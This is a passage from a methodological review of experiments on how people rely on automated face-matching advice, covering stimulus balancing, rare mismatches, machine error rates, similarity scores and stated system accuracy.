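People make more errors on harder pairs, which gives correct advice more errors to fix. Some of the apparent rise in trust with difficulty in both experiments would therefore appear even if people's trust in the machine never changed. If people who would otherwise be wrong follow correct advice 40% of the time, whatever the pair, accuracy rises by four percentage points, to 94%, on a pair that 90% of them get right alone. On a pair that 50% get right alone, it rises by 20 points, to 70%.

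Hua and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. With two seconds of viewing, 37.2% of participants' initial answers were wrong, and the advice reduced this by 14.8 percentage points, or 40% of the errors. It also removed 40% of the errors at five seconds and 38% at ten, so the share removed barely differed between viewing times. Hua and colleagues point out that participants had more chances to change their answers after a short look, because more of those answers disagreed with a highly accurate system. Hurried people do benefit more from good advice, but there is much less support for the claim that hurry makes them more deferential.

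A second problem appears in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment. When correct advice appeared, accuracy tended to improve more on harder pairs, with a correlation of −0.70 between a pair's accuracy without advice and its improvement. But in the group that never received advice, first-half accuracy and later improvement were still correlated at −0.36.

Chance is probably the main reason. Each participant saw a pair only once, so a pair's "before" and "after" figures came from different people, about 23 in each half of the control group. With so few, a pair that 75% of people would get right can easily score 66% in one half and 84% in the other. Pairs that did badly by bad luck in the first half tend to improve in the second, and pairs that did well tend to fall back. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If no pair really changes and both figures contain the same amount of chance,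 the expected correlation between starting accuracy and gain is

−√((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between the before and after figures. A ρ of 0.74, which is quite high, is enough to produce −0.36 with no real improvement at all.

The correlation with advice was significantly stronger than the one without it, so chance can't explain all of it. The rest could be because people relied more on the advice for hard pairs, or because those pairs left more room for improvement. Carragher and Hancock say that their data fit either explanation. A control group without advice accounts for chance but not for differences in room for improvement. To account for those, a researcher can report the share of errors that the advice removed, or record an answer before showing the advice on every trial and count how often people who disagreed with the machine switched to its answer.

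Barragan and colleagues gave people random advice, which can't raise accuracy overall, and measured how far it shifted their criterion, meaning their leaning towards "same" or "different". This avoids the problem of how much room people have to improve, but the shift still varies with difficulty. A sensible person follows advice more readily when they are less sure of their own impression, even if their opinion of the machine is the same. In the standard model, advice that multiplies the odds by a fixed factor moves an ideal judge's criterion by the logarithm of that factor divided by d′. Averaged over the two labels, d′ was 1.70 without masks and 0.93 with them, so a judge whose criterion moved by 0.21 on unmasked faces should move by 0.21 × 1.70 / 0.93, or 0.38, on masked ones. The observed shift was 0.45, but with about 50 people in each group, that difference is too small to interpret.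 Masks did make the advice more influential, but perhaps only because people could see less of the face.

### Making two equally hard halves

Many experiments compare the same people with and without advice, which takes two sets of face pairs. If the set shown with advice is easier, the advice will seem to help even when it does nothing. Suppose a researcher tests 20 pairs, ten matches and ten mismatches, on 100 people without advice. They average 79.5% correct, but the researcher wants about 75%.

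The researcher first removes the two easiest matches (99% and 97%) and the two easiest mismatches (98% and 96%), which leaves 16 pairs that average exactly 75%. The researcher then ranks each kind from easiest to hardest and assigns the matches to halves A and B in the order A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A, so that neither half always gets the easier of two neighbouring pairs. The mismatches are assigned in the opposite order, starting with B, so that any small advantage left over from the matches tends to cancel.

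| | Half A | Half B |
|---|---|---|
| Match pairs | 96, 76, 70, 44 | 90, 84, 62, 54 |
| Average for match pairs | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| Mismatch pairs | 92, 86, 72, 66 | 94, 80, 76, 58 |
| Average for mismatch pairs | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Overall average | 75.25% | 74.75% |

The difficulty of match and mismatch pairs should be balanced separately. Carragher and Hancock's participants leaned towards answering "different", which left more errors to correct on match pairs. Correct advice raised accuracy by 14.2 points on match pairs and 3.1 on mismatch pairs. If two halves of a set had the same average difficulty, but one had harder matches and the other harder mismatches, advice could still affect accuracy differently in each half.

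A real experiment needs many more pairs than this. Carragher and Hancock's halves had 42 of each kind, while *Let's talk about faces* split the short Glasgow test into halves with only ten of each. No person's face should appear in both halves, because faces become easier to match as they become familiar. If participants will see similarity scores, those scores should also be comparable across the two halves.

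Half the participants then judge A alone and B with advice, and the other half judge B alone and A with advice. The remaining half-point difference between the sets cancels out across the two groups. Both sets are worth trying on a few dozen new people before the main experiment. The researcher used the first 100 people's results to choose which pairs to drop, and some of the dropped pairs probably looked easy only by luck, so new people will tend to score slightly above 75%. If they score closer to 85%, the researcher can still swap in harder pairs before anyone has seen the advice.

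## Setting how often the faces differ and how often the machine errs

Impostors are far rarer at real checkpoints than mismatched pairs are in most experiments. Nobody knows their exact share, but Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) guess in *You shall not pass* that it is below 1%. A good matching system also makes few errors. An experiment that copies either rate will therefore have very few mismatches or very few machine errors to study.

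### Worse eyesight or a different leaning

When mismatches are rare, people could become worse at seeing that two faces differ, which would lower their sensitivity (d′). For example, someone who has just accepted fifty genuine documents may glance at the next one, notice a resemblance and stop looking. Alternatively, people may see the difference as well as before but want stronger evidence before they answer "different". In that case their criterion shifts towards "same" and their sensitivity is unchanged.

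A change of criterion alone can let many more impostors through. A person with a d′ of 2 and no bias toward either answer accepts 84% of match pairs and 16% of mismatch pairs. If nine pairs in ten are matches, this person gets the most answers right by moving their criterion to −ln(9) / 2, or −1.10. They then accept 98% of match pairs and 54% of mismatch pairs, so their overall accuracy rises from 84% to 93% even though they miss more than three times as many impostors. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of security when mismatches are rare, and researchers should report results for mismatch pairs separately, along with d′ and the criterion.

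The remedies also differ. A supervisor could in principle correct a criterion by asking staff to be more suspicious, though they would then also stop more genuine travellers. Greater suspicion wouldn't restore lost sensitivity.

### Experiments with rare mismatches

The best-known evidence that people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare comes from *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (Papesh and Goldinger, 2014). Participants compared faces with ID cards, using photographs taken a year and a half apart on average, and received feedback on their errors. When half the pairs were mismatches, people missed 25% of them. When only 10% were, they missed nearly 50%, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. In this and later work from the same group, asking people to deliberate and letting them reconsider their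 answers did not solve the problem. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports that security professionals also miss rare fake IDs.

Markus Bindemann and two colleagues found no such harm in 2010. Each participant judged 50 pairs. Among the first 49, one group saw 24 mismatches and the other saw none. The last pair was a mismatch for everyone, and the group that had seen no mismatches caught it at least as often as the other group. Weatherford and colleagues object that the last pair looked much more alike than the earlier mismatches, with an average similarity rating of 0.56 against 0.20. The first group had got used to obvious mismatches, which may have made them more likely to miss a subtle one. The design also gives only one critical answer per person, and the second group could have learned that mismatches were rare only from the faces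 themselves.

Baker and Bindemann (2025), in *Decision-Making Framing in Facial Image Comparison*, ran a stronger test. They told 208 people what share of the 100 pairs would be matches, either 50% or 80%, and gave no feedback. They compared the two groups on the same 40 pairs, 20 matches and 20 mismatches, so differences between faces could not affect the result. Sensitivity did not differ, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by about six to one. The criterion moved strongly towards "same" in the 80% group. Accuracy on the 40 pairs did not differ significantly either, but a leaning towards "same" helps on matches and, with sensitivity unchanged, must have made people accept more of the mismatches.

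In three experiments with students, Weatherford and colleagues varied the photographs, the feedback and how often the faces differed. Davis, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, tested far more people. They didn't tell the first participants how often the faces differed, then told new participants roughly how often.

| Experiment | People | Mismatch frequencies | How people could learn the frequency | d′ when mismatches were rare | Criterion when mismatches were rare |
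|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weatherford, same-day photographs | 91 | 80, 50, 20% | Penalty screen after errors | No clear change | Towards "same" |
| Weatherford, photographs at least 6 months apart | 83 | 90, 50, 10% | Feedback, for some groups | Lower | Towards "same", but only with feedback |
| Weatherford, selfie and ID photograph | 85 | 90, 50, 10% | Feedback, for some groups | Lower, but clearly so only with feedback on every pair | Towards "same" |
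| Baker and Bindemann | 208 | 50, 20% | Told | No change | Towards "same" |
| Davis, frequency not given | 769 | 90, 50, 10% | Only by noticing | Higher | Towards "different" |
| Davis, frequency given | 841 | 90, 50, 10% | Told roughly | Higher | No clear change |

In most of these experiments, people who knew or could learn that mismatches were rare were more inclined to answer "same". There is weaker evidence that they also became worse at telling matches from mismatches. Weatherford and colleagues found this decline only with photographs taken months or years apart, which are more realistic, but they divided 80-odd students among nine groups.

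Part of that loss may come from the way they calculated d′. When someone accepts none of the mismatch pairs, the formula for d′ gives infinity, so researchers substitute a small error rate for the zero. Weatherford and colleagues describe using 2/*N*, where *N* is the number of mismatch pairs, which gives 0.20 with ten pairs and 0.04 with fifty. Other things being equal, a person who rejected every mismatch pair would score 0.91 lower on d′ in the 10% group than in the 50% group, because the 10% group saw fewer of them. A separate analysis of the area under the curve also found a loss, so the substitution probably doesn't explain all of it. Baker and Bindemann avoided the problem by using the same number of mismatch pairs for both groups.

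Surprisingly, Davis and colleagues found that people who didn't know how often the faces differed answered "different" more readily when mismatches were rare. They may have expected an even split and looked for the missing mismatches. But the 10% version of the test contained only five mismatch pairs, the same five for everyone. The researchers had matched the difficulty of their sets using pilot results from job applicants who had scored at least 38 out of 40 on the short Glasgow test. Five pairs of average difficulty for people that good could well be easier than average for everyone else.

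Feedback affects how closely an experiment imitates a checkpoint. Weatherford and colleagues point out that officers seldom learn that they let an impostor through, but they do find out when they have stopped a genuine traveller, because the traveller produces another document. Officers therefore learn mainly that their suspicions were wrong. An experiment that reports every missed impostor gives people information that most screeners never get.

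### Rare mismatches with advice on the screen

None of those experiments included a machine. Kokje and colleagues added one in the second of their three experiments. Their 78 participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs, each pair shown with an AI prediction of "match" or "mismatch". The blocks contained 20, four and two mismatches (50%, 10% and 5%), and the AI made three wrong predictions in each block. The researchers varied the order of the blocks, gave no feedback and did not tell participants how often mismatches occurred or how accurate the AI was.

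Mismatch frequency had no significant effect on accuracy. The odds of a correct answer were 1.30 times as high in the 10% block as in the 50% block (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 2.18), and 1.08 times as high in the 5% block as in the 50% block (0.64 to 1.81). People showed little or no bias in the 50% block but leaned considerably towards answering "same" in the other two. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people adjust to how often mismatches occur.

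The experiment had too few mismatch pairs to establish this. The 5% block had only two, and the machine was wrong about one of them, so the block's evidence on how people respond to correct advice about a mismatch comes from a single pair of faces. The researchers also did not rotate pairs between blocks, and they acknowledge that the difficulty of those few pairs could have affected the averages. Relative to match pairs, results for mismatch pairs were worse in the 10% block than in the 50% block, a difference just short of significance (*p* = 0.053). The trend reversed in the 5% block, which hints that the choice of pairs did affect the results, since making mismatches rarer should not turn a harmful effect into a helpful one. The confidence interval for the 5% figure runs from 0.25 to 8.17, which is compatible with a large harm or a large benefit.

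How the wrong predictions were divided between match and mismatch pairs may also explain some of the bias. Kokje and colleagues report the number of wrong predictions for each type of pair in every block, so one can calculate how often the AI predicted a match and what criterion someone would have if they simply copied it.

| Mismatch pairs in the block | AI answered "match" | AI answered "mismatch" | Criterion from copying the AI |
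|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 21 times, 2 wrong | 19 times, 1 wrong | −0.18 |
| 4 of 40 | 35 times, 1 wrong | 5 times, 2 wrong | −0.46 |
| 2 of 40 | 37 times, 1 wrong | 3 times, 2 wrong | −0.81 |

The AI was right 92.5% of the time in every block, but in the 5% block it missed one of the two impostors, and two of its three "mismatch" predictions were false alarms. A person who followed the AI and had no expectations about frequency would have leaned further towards "same" as mismatches became rarer. To separate the effect of frequency from that of the advice, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the same blocks without predictions.

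False alarms would also outnumber correct alarms at many real checkpoints. But when the mix of match and mismatch pairs changes, the quality of a system's advice can change even if its overall accuracy stays the same. Experiment designers should set the error rate separately for match and mismatch pairs, which requires more than two mismatches.

### How many errors a good machine makes

The simulated system in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment was wrong on two of 84 pairs, which made it 97.6% accurate. A system that is 99.9% accurate errs about once in 1,000 pairs. If each participant judged 84 pairs with its help, only about one participant in twelve would see an error. A participant would have to judge about 2,000 pairs to see two errors, and at six seconds per pair that would take more than three hours.

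False matches at a checkpoint are rarer still, because they require both an impostor and an error. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor and the system wrongly accepts one impostor in 1,000. An officer would then encounter one false match per million travellers. No experiment can reproduce that rate and also measure how people respond to the error.

### Why more participants do not help

Recruiting more participants gives more responses to wrong advice, but it doesn't add new errors if everyone sees the same ones. If 1,000 participants each see the same two errors, the study gets 2,000 responses, all about the same two pairs of faces. Those responses show very precisely how people respond to those two pairs, but very little about how people respond to the machine's errors in general.

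Face pairs differ widely in difficulty, and people may consistently get some of them wrong, as *Facial Identification at a Virtual Reality Airport* notes. People will seem far too reliant on the machine if it gives wrong advice on one of those pairs, but alert if it does so on an easy pair.

A short calculation shows how little extra participants add. Let *k* be the number of error pairs and *n* the number of people who judge all of them. The uncertainty in the average result, expressed as a variance, is roughly

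*V*(pairs) / *k* + *V*(people) / *n*,

plus a term for chance in single answers, which shrinks as either number grows. In their second experiment, Kokje and colleagues estimated the variance between pairs at 1.11 and between people at 0.71. These figures are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. With two error pairs and 50 people, the formula gives 0.555 + 0.014, or 0.569. With 5,000 people it gives 0.555. A hundred times as many participants remove less than 3% of the uncertainty.

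The next table uses the same variance to show the effect on accuracy. The calculation assumes an unlimited number of participants, that 75% of people would correctly overrule the machine on a typical error pair, and that error pairs vary as much as other pairs.

| Error pairs in the experiment | Range containing 95% of possible results |
|---|---|
| 2 | 41% to 93% |
| 6 | 56% to 87% |
| 20 | 65% to 83% |

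If the machine errs on only two face pairs in an experiment, one laboratory could report that most people miss the errors and another that almost everyone catches them, just because the laboratories used different faces.

In the experiments of Kokje and colleagues, the estimate was less precise when there were fewer error pairs. In the 50% block of their second experiment, which had three error pairs, the odds of a correct answer after a wrong prediction were 0.20 times those after a correct one, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.76. Their first experiment had a similar number of people (94) but 14 error pairs, which the researchers rotated through all the conditions. The odds ratio there was 0.14, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.28. The upper limit was four times the lower one in the first experiment and nearly thirteen times in the second.

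These intervals reflect the shortage of faces because Kokje and colleagues treated face pairs, as well as participants, as random samples from a larger population. Many researchers instead average each person's answers and compare the averages. That method treats the pairs as the only ones of interest, so a highly significant result can disappear with a new set of photographs. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about face matching in general should include pairs as a random factor. With two or three error pairs, however, even this analysis leaves the answer very uncertain.

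### Getting more errors into the experiment

The simplest remedy is to make the machine err more often than a real one would, as Hua and colleagues did. They assigned its six errors to the pairs that scored closest to the network's threshold of 0.40, where a weaker system might plausibly have erred. The match pairs scored 0.42, 0.47 and 0.47, and the mismatch pairs scored 0.28, 0.35 and 0.39. Borderline match pairs tend to be hard for people too, so researchers also need to measure how well people judge the same pairs without the machine.

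The drawback is that participants then work with a less accurate machine. People who see it fail every dozen or so pairs have good reason to check its answers, and they may check less when a system fails once in 1,000. An experiment with frequent errors could therefore underestimate how much people over-rely on a very accurate system. The problem grows with the error rate. In an early experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, the fictitious system was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* warns that such low accuracy can discourage people from relying on a system at all.

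Longer sessions allow a more realistic error rate, since 1,000 pairs at 99% accuracy still contain ten machine errors. But *Understanding face matching* reports that accuracy on mismatch pairs can deteriorate as testing goes on, while accuracy on match pairs stays largely stable. Breaks may not prevent this, since *Face matching in a long task* found that enforced rest and switching desks could not maintain accuracy. A tired participant who accepts more mismatches looks just like one who has come to trust the machine too much. Researchers who choose a long session therefore need a comparison group that works equally long without the machine's advice, and should spread the machine's errors evenly throughout.

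The remaining option is to give different people different error pairs. Suppose 420 participants each judge 84 pairs and see two errors, one on a match pair and one on a mismatch pair, so the system is 97.6% accurate for everyone. If the researcher rotates the errors among 20 pairs, ten of each kind, then 42 people see wrong advice on each of those pairs and 378 see correct advice. The result then depends on errors on 20 pairs instead of two, and the researcher can compare responses to right and wrong advice on the same faces.

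Rotation also has drawbacks. Two errors per person are too few to show who is good at catching them, because each participant can only score zero, one or two. Spreading the errors across more pairs also puts more of them on pairs that no competent system would get wrong. People will catch a "same" label on two obviously different faces more easily than a realistic error, which makes them look more vigilant than they are. Using only the 20 pairs nearest the threshold limits this problem, but estimates for match and mismatch errors are still based on ten pairs each.

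For most questions about how people respond to wrong advice, combining rotation with a modest excess of errors is probably the best compromise. Raising errors from two to four per person would lower the system's accuracy to 95.2% and double the number of responses to wrong advice.

Rotation also helps when mismatches are rare. Weatherford and colleagues paired each face with another photograph of the same person for some participants and with a lookalike for others. Even if each participant in a group sees only ten mismatches, those mismatches can cover many different faces across the group, provided the researcher has two photographs of every person and a convincing lookalike for each.

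## Building and presenting the machine's advice

After deciding how many errors the machine will make, a researcher has to choose which pairs it gets wrong. They can invent the machine's answers, reverse a few of a real system's answers, or show a real system's answers unchanged. This choice limits what the experiment can show. An experiment with invented answers can show that advice changes people's answers, but it is a poor guide to whether people would catch a working system's errors.

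### Invented labels

When researchers invent the labels, they can label the same two faces "same" for one participant and "different" for another. If the answers differ by more than chance, the label must be the cause.

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments, each with 30 students at the University of Kent. Every student judged 210 pairs, of which only 15 were mismatches. A label in the corner of the screen showed a fictitious system's result as "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow. One label in five was "unresolved", and three in four of the others were correct. The unresolved pairs represented travellers whom an e-gate can't process. The researchers rotated the labels through 15 versions of the task so that no pair always had the same label.

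In the first experiment, the researchers warned students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore the labels. In the second, they gave the same warning but asked students to check each pair carefully before answering.

| Instruction | Pairs | Correct with right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Match | 81% | 76% | 72% |
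| Ignore the labels | Mismatch | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair | Match | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Mismatch | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students who were told to ignore the labels were still influenced by them. Some may have chosen to use the labels, because they knew that most were right and so had a good reason to disobey when they were unsure about a pair. The labels appeared to have about twice as much effect when students were checking them, but the difference in accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

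The "unresolved" label serves as a rough baseline for measuring how much right labels helped and wrong ones hurt in the second experiment. On match pairs, a right label raised accuracy by 11 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8. On mismatch pairs, a right label made almost no difference, while a wrong one lowered accuracy by 21 points. Fysh and Bindemann conclude that border staff are less likely to notice a wrongly accepted impostor than a wrongly rejected traveller. They may be right, but each student saw only three wrongly labelled mismatches. "Unresolved" is also not quite the same as no advice, since people could take it to mean that the pair is hard.

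The third experiment tested whether a run of good advice makes people more trusting. The first two blocks of 70 pairs contained no wrong labels, and in the first block students learned after every answer whether they had been right. The wrong labels returned in the last block, where accuracy was 25 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones on match pairs, and 39 points lower on mismatch pairs.

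These are the largest effects in the paper, but the last block contained just one wrongly labelled mismatch per student, so one side of the 39-point comparison is based on only 30 answers. On wrongly labelled pairs overall, students did significantly worse than those in the first experiment, who had been told to ignore the labels, but not significantly worse than those in the second. The second experiment is the fairer comparison because its instructions were the same. Students could also have learned something other than trust in the machine from the feedback. In a block with 65 matches and five mismatches, they learn from it that "same" is nearly always the right answer.

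John Howard and two colleagues used a simpler design with far more people in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020). They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 pairs of faces and a seven-point scale like the one Barragan and colleagues later used. They excluded 33 volunteers who misjudged two additional pairs of celebrities. Of the 343 who remained, 120 saw no labels, 120 saw labels that supposedly came from a person, and 103 saw labels that supposedly came from a computer. Each labelled booklet came in two versions with opposite labels on every pair, so the advice was right exactly half the time.

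| Label | Match pairs called "same" | Mismatch pairs called "same" | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, as one would expect with random advice. The labels moved the criterion but had no clear effect on sensitivity (d′).

According to Howard and colleagues, Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels work by drawing attention away from the faces. If so, labels should make people worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The confidence intervals for d′ overlap, which on its own is weak evidence that nothing changed, but the area under the curve, calculated from the whole seven-point scale, also varied by less than 0.02. People seem to have looked at the faces as carefully as before and then given the label some weight in their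 decision.

Howard and colleagues write that labels shifted judgements by a full step on the scale, for instance from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces showed the same person. This describes how far the label moved people's cut-off in the middle of the scale, where one step is enough to change an answer from "different" to "same". The average rating, which better describes the change in a typical answer, moved by only 0.39 of a step, and the shift was statistically significant for six of the 12 pairs.

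The advice had about the same effect whether volunteers believed it came from a computer or a person. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised the share of mismatch pairs that they accepted as the same person by 8.7 percentage points when the source was a computer and by 8.3 when it was a person. Yet when asked beforehand, 18% of the "person" group said they did not trust a human to identify someone, while only 8% of the "computer" group said they did not trust a computer to do so. An experiment that uses only computer labels can't show that people defer to machines in particular, because they may give the same weight to any second opinion.

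Both studies show that labels influence answers, but neither can show whether advice from a good system would make people more accurate, because a system that is right half the time can't help anyone who already does better than chance. Carragher and Hancock also object that random errors don't fall on the pairs a real system would get wrong, and that neither study measured participants' unaided accuracy. The second objection is too harsh on Howard and colleagues, who had a separate group without labels, although they could not compare any one person's performance with and without advice.

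### Simulated systems

Carragher and Hancock tried to make the errors more realistic while still controlling them. They reversed the Surrey network's decisions on the pairs that scored closest to its threshold, choosing equal numbers of matches and mismatches, until the simulated system had the accuracy they wanted. When several pairs had the same score, they reversed the decision on the one that people had found hardest in earlier research.

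A researcher can use this method to build a system of almost any accuracy. Carragher and Hancock's simulated systems judged between 54.8% and 97.6% of pairs correctly. An experiment with an accurate system can show how much people gain from good advice and whether they notice plausible errors.

The errors become less plausible as their number grows. To reach 54.8% accuracy, the researchers had to reverse the advice on 19 of the 42 match pairs and 19 of the 42 mismatch pairs in each half of the test. Many of those pairs must have been well away from the threshold, where a network this good would not make mistakes. The resulting advice is closer to invented labels than to the output of a real but weak system, which would have produced different scores.

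Simulated systems also lack the main advantage of invented labels, because their errors always fall on the same pairs. The researcher therefore needs results from people who judged those pairs unaided. Carragher and Hancock had these because half their participants judged each set without help.

### Real output

The remaining option is to show a real system's decisions, including its errors. Kokje and colleagues used FaceNet, a freely available network published in 2015. FaceNet calculates a distance between two faces, which is higher when they are less similar, and classifies anything above 0.40 as a mismatch. The researchers tested it on 200 pairs of male faces, half from the photographs used to create the Glasgow test and half from a collection of Arab faces. They dropped two pairs that FaceNet failed to process. It got 14 of the other 198 wrong, an accuracy of 92.9%.

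These errors are genuine, but 11 of the 14 were on Arab faces, and 88% of the participants in the first experiment were white, so they would probably have found these pairs harder than average even without the wrong advice. Accuracy was 19.3 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and some of that gap may be due to the faces. The experiment's data could show how much, because the researchers rotated the pairs through a condition without advice, so about a quarter of the participants judged each error pair unaided.

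A real system may also be unrepresentative. FaceNet made these errors on front-view photographs taken minutes apart, while the newer Surrey network made none on much harder pairs. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), by Melina Mueller and colleagues, used a more accurate research system, which classified all 160 pairs correctly. Its experiments can therefore show how far people use excellent advice, but not whether they catch errors. Researchers who use only real output must choose between a system whose errors may be unrepresentative and one that makes too few errors to study, unless they can search millions of comparisons for a current system's failures, as Edakoth and colleagues did.

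A simulated system with rotated errors is probably the best choice for most experiments on over-reliance. Invented labels are better when a researcher only wants to know whether some feature of the display, such as its wording, changes how strongly the advice influences people. The colour of the label could also matter. Fysh and Bindemann, and Kokje and colleagues, showed "same" or "match" in green and "different" or "mismatch" in red, colours that many people read as "go" and "stop", but neither study tested the effect of colour.

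### A decision alone or with a score

In principle, people can use a similarity score to judge when to doubt the machine. If the threshold is 0.50, a match declared at 0.52 is more likely to be wrong than one declared at 0.90. A person who knew this could follow the machine when the score is far from the threshold and rely on their own eyes when it is close.

Carragher and Hancock tested this by adding a score to the decision, so the line on screen read, for example, "Computer says: 0.75 (same)". They replaced the network's own scores with new values between 0 and 1, keeping the order in which it had ranked the pairs, with a threshold of 0.50 and the same spread on either side. The two wrong decisions in each half of the test had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than those of any other pair.

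Someone who distrusted every decision within 0.05 of the threshold would therefore have distrusted only the two wrong ones, though participants had no way to know this. Accuracy rose by 10.4 points with the score and by 8.0 points in the earlier experiment without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted a smaller gain with scores because they thought people would overrule too many close decisions that were correct.

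Mueller and colleagues used a finer response scale, with six points from "definitely different" to "definitely same". Their participants, all Londoners, judged each pair twice, first without advice and then with it. The advice was a score in one experiment and a decision in the other. The researchers told all participants that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate in previous tests.

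The researchers also rescaled the scores to put the threshold at 0.5, which makes it easier to remember. The raw scores ran from −0.1 to 1 with a threshold of 0.3, so the rescaling stretched the range below the threshold and compressed the range above it. A difference of 0.1 on the screen stood for 0.08 on the raw scale below the threshold and 0.14 above it. Two pairs that appeared equally far from the threshold, on opposite sides, therefore had raw scores at different distances from it.

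To measure the effect of the advice, Mueller and colleagues divided each person's change of answer by the largest change still possible in that direction. Moving from 4 ("guess same") to 5 ("think same") counts as 0.5, because the person took one of two available steps, and moving from 5 to 6 counts as 1. When people saw scores, they changed their answers more the further the score was from the threshold. The correlation between score and change was 0.68 for match pairs and 0.63 for mismatch pairs. When they saw only decisions, the correlation was close to zero for both.

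It is unclear whether showing the score helped. Sensitivity was almost identical in the two experiments. The group that saw only decisions leaned more towards "same" and so missed more mismatches, which led the researchers to recommend that users always see the score. But that group also leaned more towards "same" in the answers it gave before seeing the advice on a pair. Seeing "match" on nine pairs out of ten may have made people expect matches, as the researchers believe. The groups could also have differed from the start, because the researchers recruited them one after the other instead of assigning people at random.

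Another 111 people judged the same pairs without the machine's advice. They leaned towards "same" more than the people who saw scores, and did not differ clearly from those who saw decisions. If the groups are comparable, people would have leaned towards "same" without advice, so scores reduced that leaning and decisions alone did not cause it. The comparison is imperfect because the 111 had rated every pair for similarity before judging it.

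Kokje and colleagues combined features of both studies in their third experiment. Each of the 75 participants saw the machine's decision alone for half of 160 pairs and the decision with a similarity percentage for the other half, and answered on a six-point scale. The percentage was calculated by subtracting FaceNet's distance from 1, so a distance of 0.75 became a similarity of 25%. The threshold was therefore 60%, and a pair labelled "mismatch" could be "55% similar", which may have puzzled anyone who expected a threshold of 50%.

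| | Carragher and Hancock | Mueller and colleagues | Kokje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw scores or decisions alone | 48 and 53, separate groups | 54 and 56, separate groups | The same 75 |
| Answer | "Same" or "different" | Six-point scale | Six-point scale |
| Mismatch frequency | 50% | 10% | Pairs drawn from a set with about 50% |
| Wrong decisions each person saw | 2 of 84 | None | 12 of 160 |
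| Effect of the score on performance | Not significant | None on sensitivity | 1.1 points more accurate |
| Other effects of the score | None found | Less leaning towards "same" | More certainty, even when the machine was wrong |

The studies' accuracy results are compatible, although they seem to disagree. Kokje and colleagues compared the same people across conditions over 12,000 answers, so they could detect an effect of one point. Carragher and Hancock compared about 50 people with 50 others and could easily have missed an effect that small.

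The score's effect when the machine is wrong matters more, and only Kokje and colleagues had enough errors to study it. Showing the score multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.36 when the machine's decision was right. Their estimates imply that it multiplied those odds by about 0.73 when the decision was wrong, although that drop was not statistically significant. Seeing the score also made people more certain of their answers, about equally whether the machine was right or wrong. They did not notice this, since their ratings of their own confidence and of the system's usefulness did not reflect it. The score seems mainly to have given people a reason to believe the machine's decision.

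Kokje and colleagues suggest that this happened because they showed the score together with a decision, whereas Mueller and colleagues showed it alone, which may prompt people to weigh it for themselves. This is plausible but uncertain. Mueller and colleagues describe a score alongside a decision in their introduction, but only a score in their method. Their participants also knew the threshold, so they could work out the decision even if it wasn't shown. Mismatch frequency may also explain the difference in leaning. When the machine returns "match" nine times out of ten, only the score distinguishes one "match" from another.

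There is little evidence so far that scores help people catch errors. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, the system made no mistakes, so the people who held back on close decisions were holding back from correct advice. A fair test would randomly assign people to see the score with or without the decision, and would include a dozen or more errors near the threshold.

A score shows how similar the system rates two faces, but not why. Adding an explanation may not help much. Kokje and colleagues cite research in other fields in which explanations brought very limited benefit, or increased trust even when they were misleading. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers had the same problem with the AI's reasoning. Researchers who add explanations to a face-matching display should report the effect separately for cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong, because an explanation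 that only makes people follow the system more often will still raise accuracy if the system is good.

### Stating the system's accuracy

Telling people how often a system is right should help them decide how much weight to give its advice. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, 94 participants each judged four blocks of 48 face pairs. One block had no advice. In the other three, a line on the screen gave the system's accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown, as if each block used a different system. All the advice came from FaceNet, which was about 93% accurate throughout, so only the stated accuracy differed between these three blocks.

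Compared with no advice, the odds of a correct answer were 1.34 times as high with the 95% label, 1.19 times with the 70% label and 1.36 times with accuracy unknown. The gain with the 70% label fell just short of significance after correction (*p* = 0.056). The three conditions with advice did not differ significantly from one another, and 1.36 is practically the same as 1.34, despite the emphasis in the paper's summary on people improving most when they had no information about accuracy.

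The pattern under these averages is more informative, if tentative. People tended to follow the system more when they thought it was 95% accurate, which helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a typical participant on a typical pair did as follows:

| Stated accuracy | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
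| 95% | 95.0% | 72.7% |
| 70% | 94.0% | 79.3% |

On these figures, understating the system's accuracy lowers people's accuracy by about one point on pairs the system gets right and raises it by about seven on pairs it gets wrong. These effects cancel out when the system errs on about one pair in eight. With a more accurate system, people would make fewer errors overall if they believed the higher figure, although an agency concerned mostly with impostors might still prefer them to be wary. The individual differences between the 95% and 70% conditions were not significant, and only 14 pairs had wrong advice, so the effects could cancel out at an error rate far from one in eight. The direction of the differences agrees with Barragan and colleagues' comparison of stated accuracies of 65% and 95%.

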